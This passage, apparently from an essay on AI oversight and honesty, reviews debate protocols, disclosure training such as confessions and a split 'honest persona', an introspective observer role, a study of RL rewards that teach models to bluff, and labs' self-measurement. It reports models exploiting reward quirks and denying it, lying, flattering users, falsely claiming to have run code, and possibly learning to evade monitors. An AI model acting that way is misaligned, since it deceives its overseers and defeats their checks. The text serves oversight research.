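Unlike Goldman's novice, the judge in an ideal debate ends up with a question he can answer. Irving and his colleagues showed that ideal debaters could help a judge settle a class of problems thought to be far larger than NP, the class whose true claims have short proofs that can be checked quickly.

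"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89% of the time when two debaters, each arguing for a different digit, chose them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the debaters could quote but the judges could not read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help, while language-model judges did so 76% and 48% of the time. The debaters' advantage was their access to the text, since the judges could have followed the stories if they had been allowed to read them. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), found that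 debate helped when the text was hidden from the judge but gave mixed results when the judge saw everything and was less able than the debaters. Many overseers of AI systems will face the second kind of task.

Debate can also fail when an argument is so long that neither debater can find its flaw. The judge then has nothing to check, although the conclusion may be false. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their version, one debater divides a claim into parts and the other estimates how probable each part is, so the second can doubt the argument without locating the flaw. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as her opponent, as long as the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The proof is about ideal debaters, so it doesn't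 establish that a trained model would play the honest strategy or that a human judge would follow the rules.

### Training models to disclose misconduct

A developer can also train a model to report its own misconduct. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale et al., 2026) describes two earlier attempts. In one, OpenAI trained models to write a confession after each answer and rewarded the confession's honesty separately from the answer's quality, so a model lost nothing by admitting it had cheated. These models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. In the other, called self-report fine-tuning, researchers trained models only to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also admitted to hidden objectives in tests designed to make them conceal those objectives.

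That second result bears on the hardest problem in disclosure training, which is that developers can reward honest reports only when they can find out what happened, but need them most when they can't. A hearer who relies on a track record faces the same problem, because the record covers only claims that someone was able to check.

Dietz and colleagues tested this with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward system and to deny doing so. Because the quirks were fictional, an outsider could not recognise them from general knowledge, but the experimenters knew which answers exploited them. Dietz and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights to act as an "honest persona" and switched them on after the model had answered. The model then reviewed its answer and said whether anything was wrong with it.

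| Reviewer | Flagged answers that exploited a quirk | Cleared answers that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| An unaltered copy of the original model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

A flag from the persona has a likelihood ratio of about 21, lower than the unaltered model's 27, but the persona's clean reviews are more reliable. If half of all answers exploit a quirk, an answer that the unaltered model clears still has a 35% chance of exploiting one, compared with about 3% for an answer that the persona clears. An overseer usually wants to know whether she can stop worrying, so the reliability of a clean review matters more to her than that of a flag. But she should expect many false alarms where misconduct is rare. If one answer in a hundred exploits a quirk, only about 17% of the persona's flags will be correct.

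In another version, Dietz and colleagues left every topic related to exploiting rewards out of the persona's training, and the persona did equally well. Its honesty therefore carried over from subjects such as invented statistics to a kind of misconduct it had not practised reporting. But they trained each version only once, and they reported the best result from several ways of asking. Concealment that researchers deliberately train into a model may also be easier to undo than concealment that develops on its own.

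*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a related method that rewards accuracy instead of confession. The model gets a new role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. Both roles use the same network, so the observer can draw on the computations that produced the assistant's answer. In training, the observer might have to predict what the assistant will do next, or work out which hidden instruction shaped a reply. The researchers can check these answers against the assistant's behaviour and instructions.

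They then tested the observer on misconduct that its training had not covered, such as flattering users, lying, and claiming to have run a program. Each score below is the chance that a method rates a random case of misconduct as more suspicious than a random innocent case, averaged over five tests. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with the same training, questioned directly | 0.877 |
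| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Original assistant, questioned directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models with the observer's training | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that the observer has some privileged access, because the outside models, which learned from the same questions and answers but did not share the assistant's network, did much worse. But those models may have differed from the observer in other ways, and the paper accepts that the observer may have learned to predict the assistant's behaviour without observing any internal state. The paper covers only one model and does not test hidden objectives. When the observer reasoned before answering, it scored 0.823, about the same as an outside model that read the conversation and also reasoned first.

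These experiments give an overseer reason for cautious optimism that a model will be honest where she cannot check. The model reported on matters that its usual audience could not verify but the experimenters could, much as doctors test pain reports using temperatures the patient doesn't know. Such tests can show that honesty carries over from one checkable subject to another. We can only infer that it carries over to subjects nobody can check.

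The paper also advises developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant might learn to escape the observer's notice. An auditor faces a similar problem when their findings determine the pay of the person they audit.

### When a bluff pays more than a proof

Developers can also train dishonesty by accident. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied training that rewards a claim nobody checks. A model must classify a short program as correct or buggy. It must back a verdict of "bug" with a certificate, which is an input that makes the program fail when a checker runs it. The verdict "correct" is rewarded without a certificate.

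Let *b* be the payment for the unchecked verdict, *r* the payment for a bug report that the checker accepts, and *p* the chance that the model's attempt to demonstrate a bug succeeds. On a program with a bug, the false verdict "correct" always earns *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a bluff. An honest attempt earns *pr* on average. Honesty should therefore survive training if

$$pr > b, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

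The training method has the model answer the same question eight times and reinforces the answers that get a higher reward than the average of the eight. Suppose the reward is 1 for demonstrating a bug, 0 for a failed attempt, and 0.8 for an unchecked verdict, and the model's attempts succeed 70% of the time. If four of the eight answers are bluffs that give the unchecked verdict and four are honest attempts, the expected average reward is 0.75. The bluffs are 0.05 above it and the attempts are on average 0.05 below, so the model learns to bluff. If the reward for the unchecked verdict were 0.6, the attempts would instead be on average 0.05 above the overall average.

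Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. In the mathematics task, the guaranteed reward was for answering "I don't know", so a model that learned to bluff would claim ignorance it didn't have. They counted a model as honest if it gave the honest verdict in at least 60% of the cases where bluffing was possible, and as collapsed if it did so in at most 20%. No model trained with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended up collapsed, but the rule failed in several other ways.

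Models could stay honest when the ratio started slightly below 1, because they got better at proving their claims. On one set of puzzles, four models began with a ratio of 0.95. All four bluffed more at first, but their success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which took the ratio above 1. They finished between 68% and 85% honest. Bottman and Oblomkov compared them with models that earned the same average amount from a lottery, which paid for honest verdicts at random, whether or not the proof was valid. All the lottery models collapsed. The real check helped because it rewarded improvement, which the lottery did not. But the models had to improve before they stopped trying, and at a ratio of 0.80 they did not improve in time.

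Just above 1, honesty fell before it recovered. "Correct" is the right answer for programs without bugs, and a model that learns to say it about those also becomes more likely to say it about the others. Bottman and Oblomkov write the condition for honesty to increase at a given step of training as

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate on programs the model is still uncertain about, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from programs that are actually correct. This pull is strong at first and fades once the model learns to recognise those programs.

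The same connection causes trouble when the incentive for honesty is too strong. With *pr*/*b* at 3, two models learned to report bugs in 93% and 87% of the faulty programs. But they also came to call about half of the correct programs faulty, although before training they had recognised 80% and 74% of them as correct. A bare verdict of "bug" from the first model then had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. With *pr*/*b* at 2, neither model had become worse at recognising correct programs by the end of training. A developer should therefore keep *pr*/*b* above 1 by a margin, but not make it as high as possible.

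The models that collapsed on the puzzles could still tell the two kinds of case apart. A simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to one model's activations before this training still separated the two kinds afterwards, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 on the scale used for the observer. The failure was much closer to insincerity than to incompetence. However, these were small models, most of the thresholds come from one or two runs, and nobody has shown that they hold for the largest systems.

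A human inspector who cared only about money would face the first comparison too. If she earns £500 for a clean report and £800 for a fault she can prove, and she can prove half the faults she pursues, she makes £400 on average by pursuing a fault and £500 by filing a clean report. Raising her fee for proven faults would not make her report imaginary ones, since she would earn nothing for those. The models' false alarms came from training on one kind of program, which changed their answers about another.

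### Laboratories that measure themselves

Developers who train and test AI models have access that the public lacks. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research it has automated, based on ratings made by its own models. An outsider who wants to know how fast AI systems are taking over AI development has to rely on a company's report of how its models rated each other's work.

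The company is well placed to produce such an index because nobody else can see the work, but its ratings may be wrong. Suppose a model leads 10% of research tasks. If the rating model correctly labels 90% of these, but also mislabels 10% of the tasks that people lead as model-led, the index will be 18%. If a later rating model mislabels only 5% of the people's tasks, the index will fall to 13.5% although the true share has not changed. A company that uses the same rating model throughout can measure changes in the share better than the share itself.

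It is also unclear whether a company would want such an index to be too high or too low, because a high figure may impress investors and alarm regulators. The reader therefore doesn't know whether to adjust it up or down.

An outside evaluator working inside the company could draw 200 tasks at random and have people rate them without seeing the model's ratings. That would be enough to estimate a share of about 10% to within roughly 4 percentage points, and to find out whether the model's ratings were systematically too generous. An evaluator who stayed could also follow up on employees' concerns, which might have made a difference at Boeing. An occasional auditor would see less and depend more on documents the company chose to prepare, but might more easily stay independent of the people she was judging.

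Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator, so the regress would not end. But they could learn facts that bear on her sincerity, such as who chose her, who pays her, and whether she can lose her access by publishing bad news. If the company can block her report, the public is like a buyer who sees only the laboratory tests a product has passed.
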